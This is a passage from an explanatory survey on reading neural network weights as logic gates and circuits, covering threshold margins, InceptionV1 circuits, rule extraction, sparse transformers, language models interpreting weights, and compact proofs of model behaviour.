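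Adding a second layer makes it possible to compute XOR. One hidden neuron computes OR and another computes AND, using the weights and biases above. An output neuron that gives OR a weight of 1 and AND a weight of −1, with a bias of −0.6, then computes XOR, because it is on only when OR is on and AND is off. The hidden neurons could instead compute "x₁ and not x₂" and "x₂ and not x₁", with the output neuron computing OR. McCulloch and Pitts note that an indefinite number of differently wired networks can compute any given expression. The limit on XOR applies only to threshold neurons. A bilinear unit can compute (x₁ − x₂)², which equals XOR for inputs of 0 and 1.

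### What a gate label assumes

The inequalities hold only if every input is 0 or 1, but activations in a ReLU network can be any nonnegative number. The AND neuron switches on for inputs of 2 and 0, although only one is active, and stays off for inputs of 0.7 and 0.7, although both are active.

One also has to know which values stand for off and on. If they are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the OR neuron with a bias of −0.5 computes AND, because an input that is on now cancels one that is off.

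Finally, later layers must treat the neuron's output as on or off. A ReLU neuron outputs the amount by which its input sum exceeds the threshold, so the OR neuron outputs 0, 0.5 or 1.5 for zero, one or two active inputs. A later neuron that receives this output with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25 activates when at least one input is active. With a bias of −1, it activates only when both are active, so the supposed OR gate works as an AND gate for that neuron.

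This is enough to stop the network from computing XOR. The table compares threshold neurons in the hidden layer with ReLU neurons that have the same weights and biases.

| Inputs on | Hidden outputs (OR, AND), threshold | Output neuron's sum | Hidden outputs, ReLU | Output neuron's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | −0.6 | 0, 0 | −0.6 |
| One | 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.5, 0 | −0.1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | −0.6 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.4 |

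With ReLU neurons, the network computes AND. Someone who correctly labelled the hidden neurons "OR" and "AND" and then combined those labels logically would get the wrong answer. Changing the output weights to 1 and −3 and the bias to −0.25 restores XOR.

### How safely a neuron keeps to its gate

Real activations are never exactly 0 or 1, so it helps to know how much error a gate can tolerate. If a neuron gives the right answer for every combination of inputs, its margin m is the smallest distance between its weighted sum and zero. The AND neuron's sums are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so its margin is 0.5.

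If each input is off by at most ε, the sum changes by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The neuron therefore keeps to its gate as long as

ε < m / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

We can call the right-hand side the tolerance, which is 0.25 for the AND neuron. Multiplying the weights and the bias by ten also multiplies the margin by ten but doesn't change the tolerance, so the tolerance is the better number to report.

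Gates with many inputs are sensitive to small errors in those inputs. An AND gate over ten inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −9.5, has a tolerance of only 0.05. If all ten inputs are at 0.95, the sum is exactly zero and the neuron stays off.

The margin also has to cover the inputs that the label leaves out. Suppose the two-input AND neuron has a hundred other inputs with a weight of 0.01 each. If they are all on, they add 1 to the sum, which is twice the margin. Either of the two named inputs can then switch the neuron on by itself, so the neuron computes OR instead of AND. Checking a label that names two inputs therefore requires a bound on the combined effect of all the others, calculated from their weights and the largest activations they reach.

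### Dog heads and cars in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues report that some circuits in InceptionV1 implement AND, OR or XOR over high-level visual features. In one example, a circuit for dog heads, the network has two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. The network then has neurons that respond to heads facing either way. They call this pattern "unioning over cases" and say that the mutual inhibition gives the circuit some XOR-like properties.

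How close it comes to XOR depends on the strength of the inhibition. In a simplified version, let l and r be 1 if there is early evidence of a left-facing or right-facing head, and let c be the strength of the inhibition:

left detector = ReLU(l − cr), right detector = ReLU(r − cl)

If the final neuron adds the outputs of the two detectors, it gives 1 when there is evidence for only one direction and 2(1 − c) when there is evidence for both, as long as c is at most 1. Without inhibition (c = 0), the second value is 2, so the neuron counts the directions that have evidence. With c = 0.5 it is 1, so the neuron computes OR, and with c = 1 it is 0, so the neuron computes XOR. The arrows and signs are the same for OR and XOR.

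The real circuit is harder to label. Each connection is a convolution, so its weight depends on the relative position of the two features. The final neurons respond to left-facing and right-facing heads in regions that extend in different directions, so "both on" could mean two heads in one place or two heads side by side. Olah and colleagues also mention more direct connections that let parts of a head influence the final neurons without going through the left and right pathways. These could activate a final neuron when both pathways are off.

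The weights are approximate because many of the neurons come after two successive convolutions, and Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of these together, ignoring the ReLU in between. Making the label exact would require the sums with that ReLU included, the biases, the range of each detector's activation, a bound on the direct pathways, and the level at which later neurons respond. It would also require images with both kinds of evidence in the same place, because OR and XOR differ only in this case. Such images are presumably rare among photographs, so someone would have to make them.

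Another neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. Positive weights from both parts are consistent with either an AND gate or an OR gate. The neuron is an AND gate only if neither wheels alone nor windows alone can activate it, even when the detector for that part reaches its highest activation. If very clear wheels are enough, the neuron is adding up evidence, and "wheels AND windows" describes its behavior only on typical images. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly seem to detect other things, especially dogs, so the gate no longer corresponds to a single neuron.

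### Extracting rules from trained neurons

Some methods derive rules from the weights automatically. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, started with rules about DNA from the biological literature, converted them into a network, trained it on examples and extracted the improved rules. They assumed that every unit's activation is close to 0 or 1 and that training does not change what a unit stands for.

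Searching for every set of inputs that is sufficient to switch a unit on is the obvious way to extract rules, but the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the resulting list can hide a simple pattern. In one example, a unit has equal weights from B, C and D and the opposite weight from E. The search returns four rules, which are together equivalent to the single rule that the unit is on if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E} are true.

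Towell and Shavlik's algorithm looks for such "M of N" rules. It groups inputs with similar weights, replaces the weights in each group with their average and removes groups that cannot affect whether the unit is on. It then retrains the biases and writes out the rules. One unit in their paper has four inputs with a weight of 1.1 and three with a weight of 6.1, and the algorithm reduces it to "at least 2 of 3". This is valid if the threshold lies between 10.5 and 12.2. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to only 10.5, while two heavy inputs add up to 12.2, so the light inputs cannot change whether the unit is on.

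On two DNA tasks, the rules agreed with the network on 93% and 99% of the training examples, but on only 31% and 10% of the examples that the network got wrong. The rules therefore usually fail to reproduce the network's mistakes, which an auditor often wants to find. Towell and Shavlik attribute such differences mostly to the combined effect of low-weight links that the rules omit. The averaging and retraining also change the network, so the final rules can be exact only for the changed version.

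### Compiling whole networks

If a network consists entirely of threshold gates with inputs of 0 and 1, one can convert it into a Boolean circuit without any loss. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a neuron that is on when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

Either A or B is enough to activate the neuron when C is off, but both are needed when C is on. This is the same as "at least 2 of {A, B, not C}", and the neuron follows this rule with a margin of 0.42 and a tolerance of 0.13.

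Shi and colleagues convert each neuron in this way, connect the resulting circuits as in the network, and then rewrite the whole as a circuit that can answer certain questions quickly and exactly. These circuits can become too large to build, since in the worst case the circuit for one neuron with n inputs grows like 2^(n/2). Rounding the weights helps a great deal. For a single neuron with 256 inputs, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, rounding to two digits kept accuracy at 98.6%, while all ten attempts at five digits ran out of memory. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) still describes the earlier exact methods as limited to small networks.

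Shi and colleagues also compiled a small convolutional network that performs the same task on black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. The network was 98.74% accurate, and its circuit has 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. The circuit allowed them to prove statements about all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. For example, three white pixels in one image of a zero guarantee the answer "zero", whatever the other 253 pixels are. They filled in those other pixels to resemble a one, which produced an image that the network misclassifies. They also proved that the output never depends on one of the filters in the second layer.

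However, the circuit does not explain the network in terms a person would use, because none of its 5,900 nodes has an assigned meaning. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network only picks out pixels that separate the training images well, and has not learned the conceptual difference between a zero and a one.

An exact circuit can also have a different structure from the network. In *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2019) convert the yes/no decisions of ReLU networks into ANDs and ORs of linear classifiers, without requiring inputs of 0 or 1. Their conversion replaces a maximum with an OR, because the larger of two numbers is at least zero exactly when at least one of them is. It replaces a minimum with an AND, because the smaller is at least zero exactly when both are. A ReLU takes the maximum of its input and zero, and a negative weight turns that maximum into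 a minimum.

One of Snyder and Vishwanath's networks has about 700,000 parameters and classifies points in a plane. An OR of six linear classifiers makes exactly the same decisions, but they stress that this circuit does not resemble the network's architecture. It therefore cannot confirm a claim about what particular neurons do. They also have no efficient way to find the patterns of active neurons needed to build such a circuit in higher dimensions.

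McCulloch and Pitts replaced networks that change through learning with fictitious networks whose connections stay fixed, but warned that the formal equivalence between the two was not a "factual explanation".

### Networks trained as gates

One can also train a network of logic gates from the start. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses networks in which each unit computes one of the 16 possible logic functions of two inputs, including XOR. During training, each unit is an adjustable mixture of all 16 functions, and afterwards a single gate replaces the mixture. The wiring between units is random and fixed. All signals in the finished network are exactly 0 or 1, so the gate labels need no margin.

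Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on tables of personal data, such as income and credit records. They used a SAT solver, a program that either finds inputs that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist, to check whether changing only a person's gender or ethnicity could change a prediction that the network makes with more than a given confidence. For every model except the credit models with more than 100 gates per layer, they needed at most eight hours to find the lowest confidence threshold at which this is impossible.

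These proofs do not require anyone to understand the gates, but a circuit claim does. A complete list of gates gives every step of the calculation but not what the intermediate signals represent. Working that out can be hard because the largest networks have about 900 gates. The wiring is also random, so the two inputs to a gate may have no meaningful relation to each other.

### Logical labels without weights

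Some researchers assign logical expressions to neurons without examining the incoming weights. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, fit expressions such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" to a neuron's activations. They count the neuron as on at the image positions where its activation is in the top 0.5%, and compare those positions with human annotations for 1,105 concepts. An expression's score is the number of positions where the expression is true and the neuron is on, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. The search adds one concept at a time and keeps the ten highest-scoring expressions at each step.

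For one neuron, the best single label was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A ten-term expression showed that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general, though not to football fields, and raised the score to 0.17. Across the layer's 512 neurons, the average score rose from 0.059 with one term to 0.099 with ten. This is a clear improvement, but on average the expression and the neuron still overlap on only about a tenth of the positions marked by either.

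The operators in these expressions need not correspond to gates. Mu and Andreas labelled one neuron "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but recognised that it responds to vertical rails, for which they had no annotation. A single large weight from a rail detector would produce this label, as would three weights from separate object detectors with a bias that lets any one of them activate the neuron. The researchers also chose the 0.5% cutoff, which is unrelated to the neuron's bias. In a second experiment, on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they counted every activation above zero as on, which matches the ReLU's threshold.

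Later methods improve the fit. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) assigns separate expressions to different ranges of activation, instead of treating a neuron as either on or off. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) searches for the highest-scoring expression, which the original search can miss. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human annotations with ones made by other models, so users can add their own concepts. All three still measure overlap with activations. To turn such a label into a claim about a gate, one would have to find the earlier features that correspond to its terms, then check their weights and the neuron's bias against the inequalities.

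## Testing a reading by rebuilding the circuit and predicting its failures

A description of a circuit can be right about every weight and gate it includes and still be wrong because it leaves out something that matters. Researchers can test the whole description in two ways. They can build a copy of the circuit by hand from the description alone and compare its behaviour with the original's. They can also use the description to predict which inputs the network will get wrong, then run the network on those inputs.

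If a network is right 99% of the time, anyone who knows the task can predict its output 99% of the time without knowing how the network works. But predicting a particular wrong answer usually requires knowing something about the mechanism.

### Curve detectors and a copy built by hand

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one, with one weight for each position of the early feature relative to the later neuron. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors have the same orientation, the strong positive weights form the shape of the curve. The later neuron is therefore most active when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron.

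This pattern rotates with the detector. Let W(θ, φ, p) be the weight at position p from an early detector with orientation φ to a later one with orientation θ. Turning everything by the same angle α should leave the weight roughly unchanged:

W(θ + α, φ + α, p rotated by α) ≈ W(θ, φ, p)

Someone who has read the weights into one curve detector can predict the weights into the rest of the family by rotating them, then check the predictions against the actual weights. The match can only be approximate for most angles, because a square grid maps exactly onto itself only under rotations by multiples of 90°.

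In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the main ideas of this algorithm to build an artificial version from scratch. Edge filters feed line detectors, line detectors feed early curve detectors, and both kinds of detector feed the final curve detectors. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes the copy as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program that filled in the weights. The copy has around 50,000 parameters. If the researchers had tuned each one separately, a good match with the original circuit would be weak evidence that they understood it. A short program can only produce that many weights by following a few general rules, so the match is evidence for those rules.

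Cammarata and colleagues compared the two networks by drawing curves with a range of radii and orientations and measuring how strongly each neuron responded. They conclude that the artificial neurons "approximate" the natural ones. This is a weaker result than an error below a limit fixed in advance, because readers must judge for themselves whether the response patterns are similar enough. The copy was also less robust than the original to changes in colour and texture. The description therefore covers how the neurons respond to shape, but not everything that keeps their responses stable when colour and texture change.

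Some of what is missing may be in the many small weights that Olah and colleagues could not explain. The copy responds to drawn curves without reproducing each of these connections, but they could still matter on other inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 small incoming weights of size w with random signs, and every sender has an activation of 1. Most of the contributions cancel, leaving a total of typically about √1000 × w, or 32w. An unusual input that activates only the senders with positive weights would produce a total of about 500w. Weights with a negligible effect on ordinary images can therefore determine the neuron's response to rare ones.

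A copy that behaves like the original could still work differently inside, as He and colleagues' 30 parity networks did. The hand-built curve detectors are better evidence than matching behaviour alone, because their design came from reading the original's weights.

InceptionV1 has separate pathways for animals facing left and right, so removing a detector from one pathway should mainly affect animals facing that way. Olah reports that when researchers removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

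### A puzzle that sampling cannot solve

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a network with all its weights and challenged readers to find out what it does. The network takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost every input. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student solved the puzzle. He began with the last two layers, as the puzzle suggested, and saw that all the weights were whole numbers, which meant that someone had designed the network by hand.

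The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons in three groups of 16. The groups have the same weights, but their biases differ by 1. Each group handles the same 16 bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255) computed by the earlier layers. If v is one of these bytes and x is a reference value stored in the biases, the three neurons for that byte compute ReLU(v − x − 1), ReLU(v − x) and ReLU(v − x + 1). The last layer combines them with weights of 1, −2 and 1:

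| v − x | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The sum is 1 if the byte equals its reference value and 0 for any other whole number. The final neuron adds up the results for all 16 bytes and has a bias of −15, so it is an AND gate with 16 inputs. Its sum is 1 if all the bytes match, but exactly 0 if only 15 match, so it stays off. The gate has no margin for error and is reliable only because every value in the network is a whole number.

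Someone who could only run the network would probably conclude that it always outputs 0. If the 16 bytes behave like random numbers, the chance that a given text matches them all is 1 in 256¹⁶, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. Gradient descent, which adjusts an input step by step to raise the output, does not help either. The weighted sum is flat wherever a byte is more than 1 away from its target, so small changes to the input don't show which direction raises the output. Jane Street designed the network to block this approach. Reading two layers of weights is enough to learn that the network tests for one particular 16-byte value and to recover that value.

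*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a write-up by another solver, counts 2,721 linear layers in the network. The layers before the final test compute a slightly faulty version of MD5, a hash function that turns text into 16 bytes and is hard to run backwards. One solver spent about five days trying to reverse it. He then checked his reading by running known words through an ordinary hash program and comparing the results with the network's. Once they agreed, he used the program to search for the text that produces the required value, because the program ran about 1,000 times faster than the network. Comparing results this way is the same kind of test as building the artificial curve detectors, except that the values have to match exactly.

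### Training networks to have few weights

The Jane Street network is readable because people designed it. In a trained network, each neuron typically contributes to several features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives this as one reason the weights are hard to read directly. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to make trained transformers easier to read by leaving them very few nonzero weights. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can exchange information with only a few entries of the residual stream, which they call channels. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels.

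To measure whether this helped, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. The search learns an on/off switch for every node and penalises both errors and circuit size. Nodes that are off stay fixed at their average activation over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

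Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts text equally well. A small circuit is easier to read, but that does not mean anyone understands it. Gao and colleagues therefore interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and used activation patching to check the meanings they had assigned to the nodes.

The circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An attention head uses the quote detector to find the opening mark and copies the quote type classifier's value to the end of the string. The head finds the opening mark because the last token always produces the same positive query, so the attention score is high where the detector is active and low elsewhere. A positive copied value favours a double mark, and a negative one favours a single mark.

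Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text, so a reading of this circuit based on code with one string may be incomplete for other code.

Another task requires the model to remember whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. An attention head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token where the code assigns its value. When the variable appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it. This circuit uses seven attention channels with 100 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues consider it only partly disentangled and think it might be hard to understand without examples of the task.

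### Counting brackets by taking an average

The third circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. A flat list such as [1, 2 needs one, and a nested list such as [[1, 2 needs two. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 adds these up in a single value channel, which is active only at opening brackets.
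2. The head attends about equally to every earlier token, because its queries are close to zero and its keys are constant. Its output is therefore the average of the bracket signal over the whole context. It writes this average to another channel, whose size represents the nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes/no decision. It uses the depth as its query and compares the resulting attention score with that of an attention sink, a fixed alternative that absorbs attention when nothing else scores highly. If the depth is large enough, the head attends to the list and makes the model output two closing brackets.

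Since the circuit takes an average, its depth signal is proportional to the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. The length of the text therefore affects the answer, although it should not. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the attention score for the list is 200 times the average, the score for the sink is always 15, and the softmax compares only these two.

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention to the list | Closing brackets |
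|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.7% | One (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 99.3% | Two (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | 96% | Two (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.7% | One (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the model. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list made it use only one. The second failure also occurred in the full model, before pruning, and varied with the size of the depth signal exactly as the circuit implies.

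The predicted failure on long lists is strong evidence for the averaging step, because a circuit that correctly tracked open and closed brackets would pass the original task equally well but would not fail on long lists. The prediction also concerns inputs unlike those Gao and colleagues used to find the circuit, so it tests more than the circuit's fit to that data.

Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists, so the weakness is not peculiar to sparse models. The dense models may use the same kind of average, but the shared failure does not prove this, because many methods could work less well on long inputs. Confirming it would require finding a depth signal in a dense model that shrinks in proportion to length.

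The bracket circuit is also much harder to isolate than the quote circuit. Gao and colleagues draw a simplified version with 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the quote circuit's four main components. The simplified version also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which add 1,217 edges. In a few places, Gao and colleagues removed apparently redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition, although they think it was harmless here. They acknowledge that replacing nodes with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and other researchers have challenged circuits found by pruning.

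### From sparse models to dense ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect to train leading models this way. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

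They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. The training rewards the sparse model if replacing one of the dense model's activations with a translated one barely changes the dense model's output.

With such a pair, one can read a circuit in the sparse model and test the reading in the dense one. Gao and colleagues gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the quote type channel to its value for a single mark, and they used a bridge to translate this change for the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, on code ending in "return True", they changed a channel that indicates whether a line should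 end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was smaller. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. Both tests show that the dense model responds to the translated change, but not that it uses the sparse model's circuit to compute the quote type or the colon.

### Language models as readers of weights

Reading a circuit by hand is slow, so some researchers have asked whether a language model could do it. Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given the weights of small networks as text, could often tell what a network had learned to do, repair networks that failed and write new ones without training. They call this weight-space programming.

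Two studies from November 2026 tested such claims with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeats the experiments of Takehi and colleagues, mostly on new networks. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tests only reading, with experiments designed for that purpose. Ahmed's study does not replicate Kundu's, and Ahmed states that it does not replicate the work of Takehi and colleagues either.

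Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights on five sets of images and gave Claude all the weights as text. Claude could not run code or the networks, and the prompts did not name the images or the classes. Claude was good at inferring facts from simple arithmetic. For example, one network had stopped training after three updates. Its normalisation layers keep a running estimate of variance that starts at 1, and each update retains 90% of the old estimate. After three updates, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains, and many of the recorded values were close to this. Claude correctly concluded that training had lasted about three steps.

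Claude also had to work out whether a network had learned from colour images or from grey ones copied into three colour channels. With grey images, the weights for the three channels receive identical updates, so any differences between them date from before training. The software's default starting values allow a difference of at most 0.385. A larger difference would have ruled out grey images, but Claude found none. The images were grey, but two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed below the limit, so small differences do not establish that a network learned from grey images.

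Claude did much worse at identifying what the outputs meant. CIFAR-10 is a well-known set of photographs with four classes of vehicles and six of animals, numbered in a standard order. Claude correctly found these two groups of outputs in the weights of a CIFAR-10 network. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which changes neither the network's accuracy nor the structure of its weights. Claude found the groups at their new positions but named the classes as if they were still in the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong.

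Claude also mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognises CIFAR-10 animals. It correctly linked a green feature to one of the outputs, but called that output "frog" when it stood for trees. In several answers, Claude said it had not followed the features through the middle layers. Most of these results come from single runs, and tracing so many weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. The results show how Claude arrived at its answers under these conditions, but they don't measure the most it could do with tools.

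Kundu used more attempts per network, fixed the grading rules in advance and included ten untrained networks, all of which Claude recognised as untrained. The table compares the reading results but does not rank the two models, because most of the networks differed between the two studies.

| Task | Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | Kundu, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 games | 14 of 20 attempts, 3 of 4 games |
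| Name the shape an image generator draws | 3 of 3 shapes | 9 of 15 attempts, but took circles for handwritten digits |
| Name the language of the training text | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts, answering "English" every time |
| Find the attention heads that copy | Exact in all 3 models | Included the right head in 15 of 15 attempts, often with extra ones |
| Pick the sycophantic model from a pair | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

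Claude's identification of copying heads is the best evidence that it can read a circuit. It could analyse the weights in Python but could not run the model. Without being told how, it multiplied each head's matrices, examined their eigenvalues and compared composition scores with those of random matrices, as Elhage and colleagues had done. Kundu had already measured which heads copy by running the full models. In every attempt, all the heads Claude named scored higher on Kundu's measure than any it left out. But in one model it never found the strongest previous-token head, because it had assumed that such heads occur only in the first layer.

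Other correct answers relied partly on recall. The game-playing networks take the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory as input. Claude identified which bytes had the largest weights, then recalled from published lists what those bytes stand for in the game. This worked for Pong and Breakout but not for Ms. Pac-Man, for which Claude recalled no list that fit.

Kundu also tested networks for four simple control tasks, all with the same number of inputs and the same number of outputs. These counts happened to match those of LunarLander, a well-known task, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu repeated the experiment with different counts, but they turned out to match another benchmark, which became the most common answer. In this second experiment, Claude was right all 7 times its answer mentioned unused inputs or padding, and wrong the other 21 times.

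A correct answer can also come with an unconfirmed explanation. In the last row of the table, one model in each pair had learned to repeat the user's suggested answer. Claude picked that model every time and named an attention head as the location of the difference. Kundu tested whether each named head attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model than in the other. None of the heads Claude named from the weights alone passed, but all six passed when Claude could also look at attention patterns. The failures do not refute the readings from weights alone, because those readings were about what the heads copy and the test measured where they attend. Kundu did not ablate the heads to check the readings.

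Repairing a network is a different kind of test, but a repair can succeed without a correct reading. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. Kundu's network always pushed the car right, and it never reached the top. Claude diagnosed this correctly, and its best edit changed 1.5% of the weights and raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. But the edit added a standard strategy, pushing in whichever direction the car is already moving, and made its signal strong enough to override the trained neurons. Someone who knew the task and the network's layout could have done the same without understanding the original weights.

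The repair of a language model has a similar ambiguity. After at most 50 batches of practice problems, Claude edited the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its score on a mathematics test from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. Takehi and colleagues had reported a similar improvement from removing an internal direction that caused the model to repeat itself. Claude's edits instead rescaled the final normalisation and changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of a marker that ends the model's reasoning. Rescaling the normalisation, which has the same effect as making the model's choice of words more random, raised the score to between 20.9% and 22.1% on its own, so about a third of the gain required no knowledge of any circuit.

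To test more directly whether a language model can follow a calculation through a network, Ahmed proposes giving it the weights and one specific input and asking for the exact outputs. Remembering a well-known image dataset would not help, because the answer depends on every layer.

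## Proving a reading and deciding between rival readings

A hand-built copy or a correctly predicted mistake supports a reading of the weights only on the inputs someone has tried. For a small network, researchers can sometimes use the reading to prove how the network behaves on every input. Trying to write such a proof can also expose gaps in a reading, which helped with a dispute between two research groups that had interpreted the same kind of network differently.

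### Shorter proofs from better readings

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but there are usually far too many inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a good reading should make most of this work unnecessary. They therefore judge a reading by the length of the proof it allows and the accuracy the proof guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a general way to score explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

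Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention head and no MLP layers. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all lists.

According to their reading, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The weights fit this well. The matrix of attention scores for all pairs of numbers is almost entirely one pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next. In this pattern, the score rises with the size of the number attended to and hardly depends on the number at the current position. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. In the copying matrix, attending to a number raises that number's logit more than any other, except for numbers below about 7. These exceptions matter little because only about one list in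 7,000 consists entirely of such small numbers.

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists. Gross and colleagues first reduce this number by considering only lists with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. They prove, roughly, that if the model is right on every simplified list made from a given list while keeping its largest and last numbers, it is also right on the given list. The proof works because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. That leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of numbers to check.

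They shorten the proof further by using more of the reading, namely that small numbers get little attention. They treat all sufficiently small third numbers as one case and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them. The table shows the averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check simplified lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
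| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The guarantee drops because each shortcut replaces an exact calculation with a worst case, not because the models become less accurate.

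The drop depends on how well one understands the parts. Suppose two components contribute −5 and 5 to a score on some inputs, and 5 and −5 on the others. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate worst cases gives −10. If one knows which property of the input changes both contributions, one can add them before taking the worst case. A trick of this kind accounts for half of the guarantee in the last row, which would otherwise be 34.9%.

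Gross and colleagues also compared models using proofs of the same length. Several proofs replace the matrix of attention scores with its single strongest pattern. The bound tended to be higher for models in which this pattern was more dominant, so a more faithful reading gave a better bound. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance explained 41% of the variation in the bound.

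### Why small leftovers defeat short proofs

The attention scores come from a product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof by approximating each matrix separately with its main pattern. Each approximation had only a small error, but the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

To see why, suppose we approximate four matrices, with 32 dimensions between each adjacent pair, and every entry of each leftover is either 0.1 or −0.1. Each entry in the product of the four leftovers is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each 0.0001 in size. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about 0.02 in size. But a proof that doesn't multiply out the matrices has to allow for all the terms having the same sign, which gives a total of 3.3.

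Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors cancel, but it would also make the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors do not build up from layer to layer. A reading can therefore be correct about everything that matters and still not lead to a useful short proof. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. Their models have one layer and no MLPs or layer normalisation, so they avoid several difficulties of real language models.

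### Checking every step by sampling

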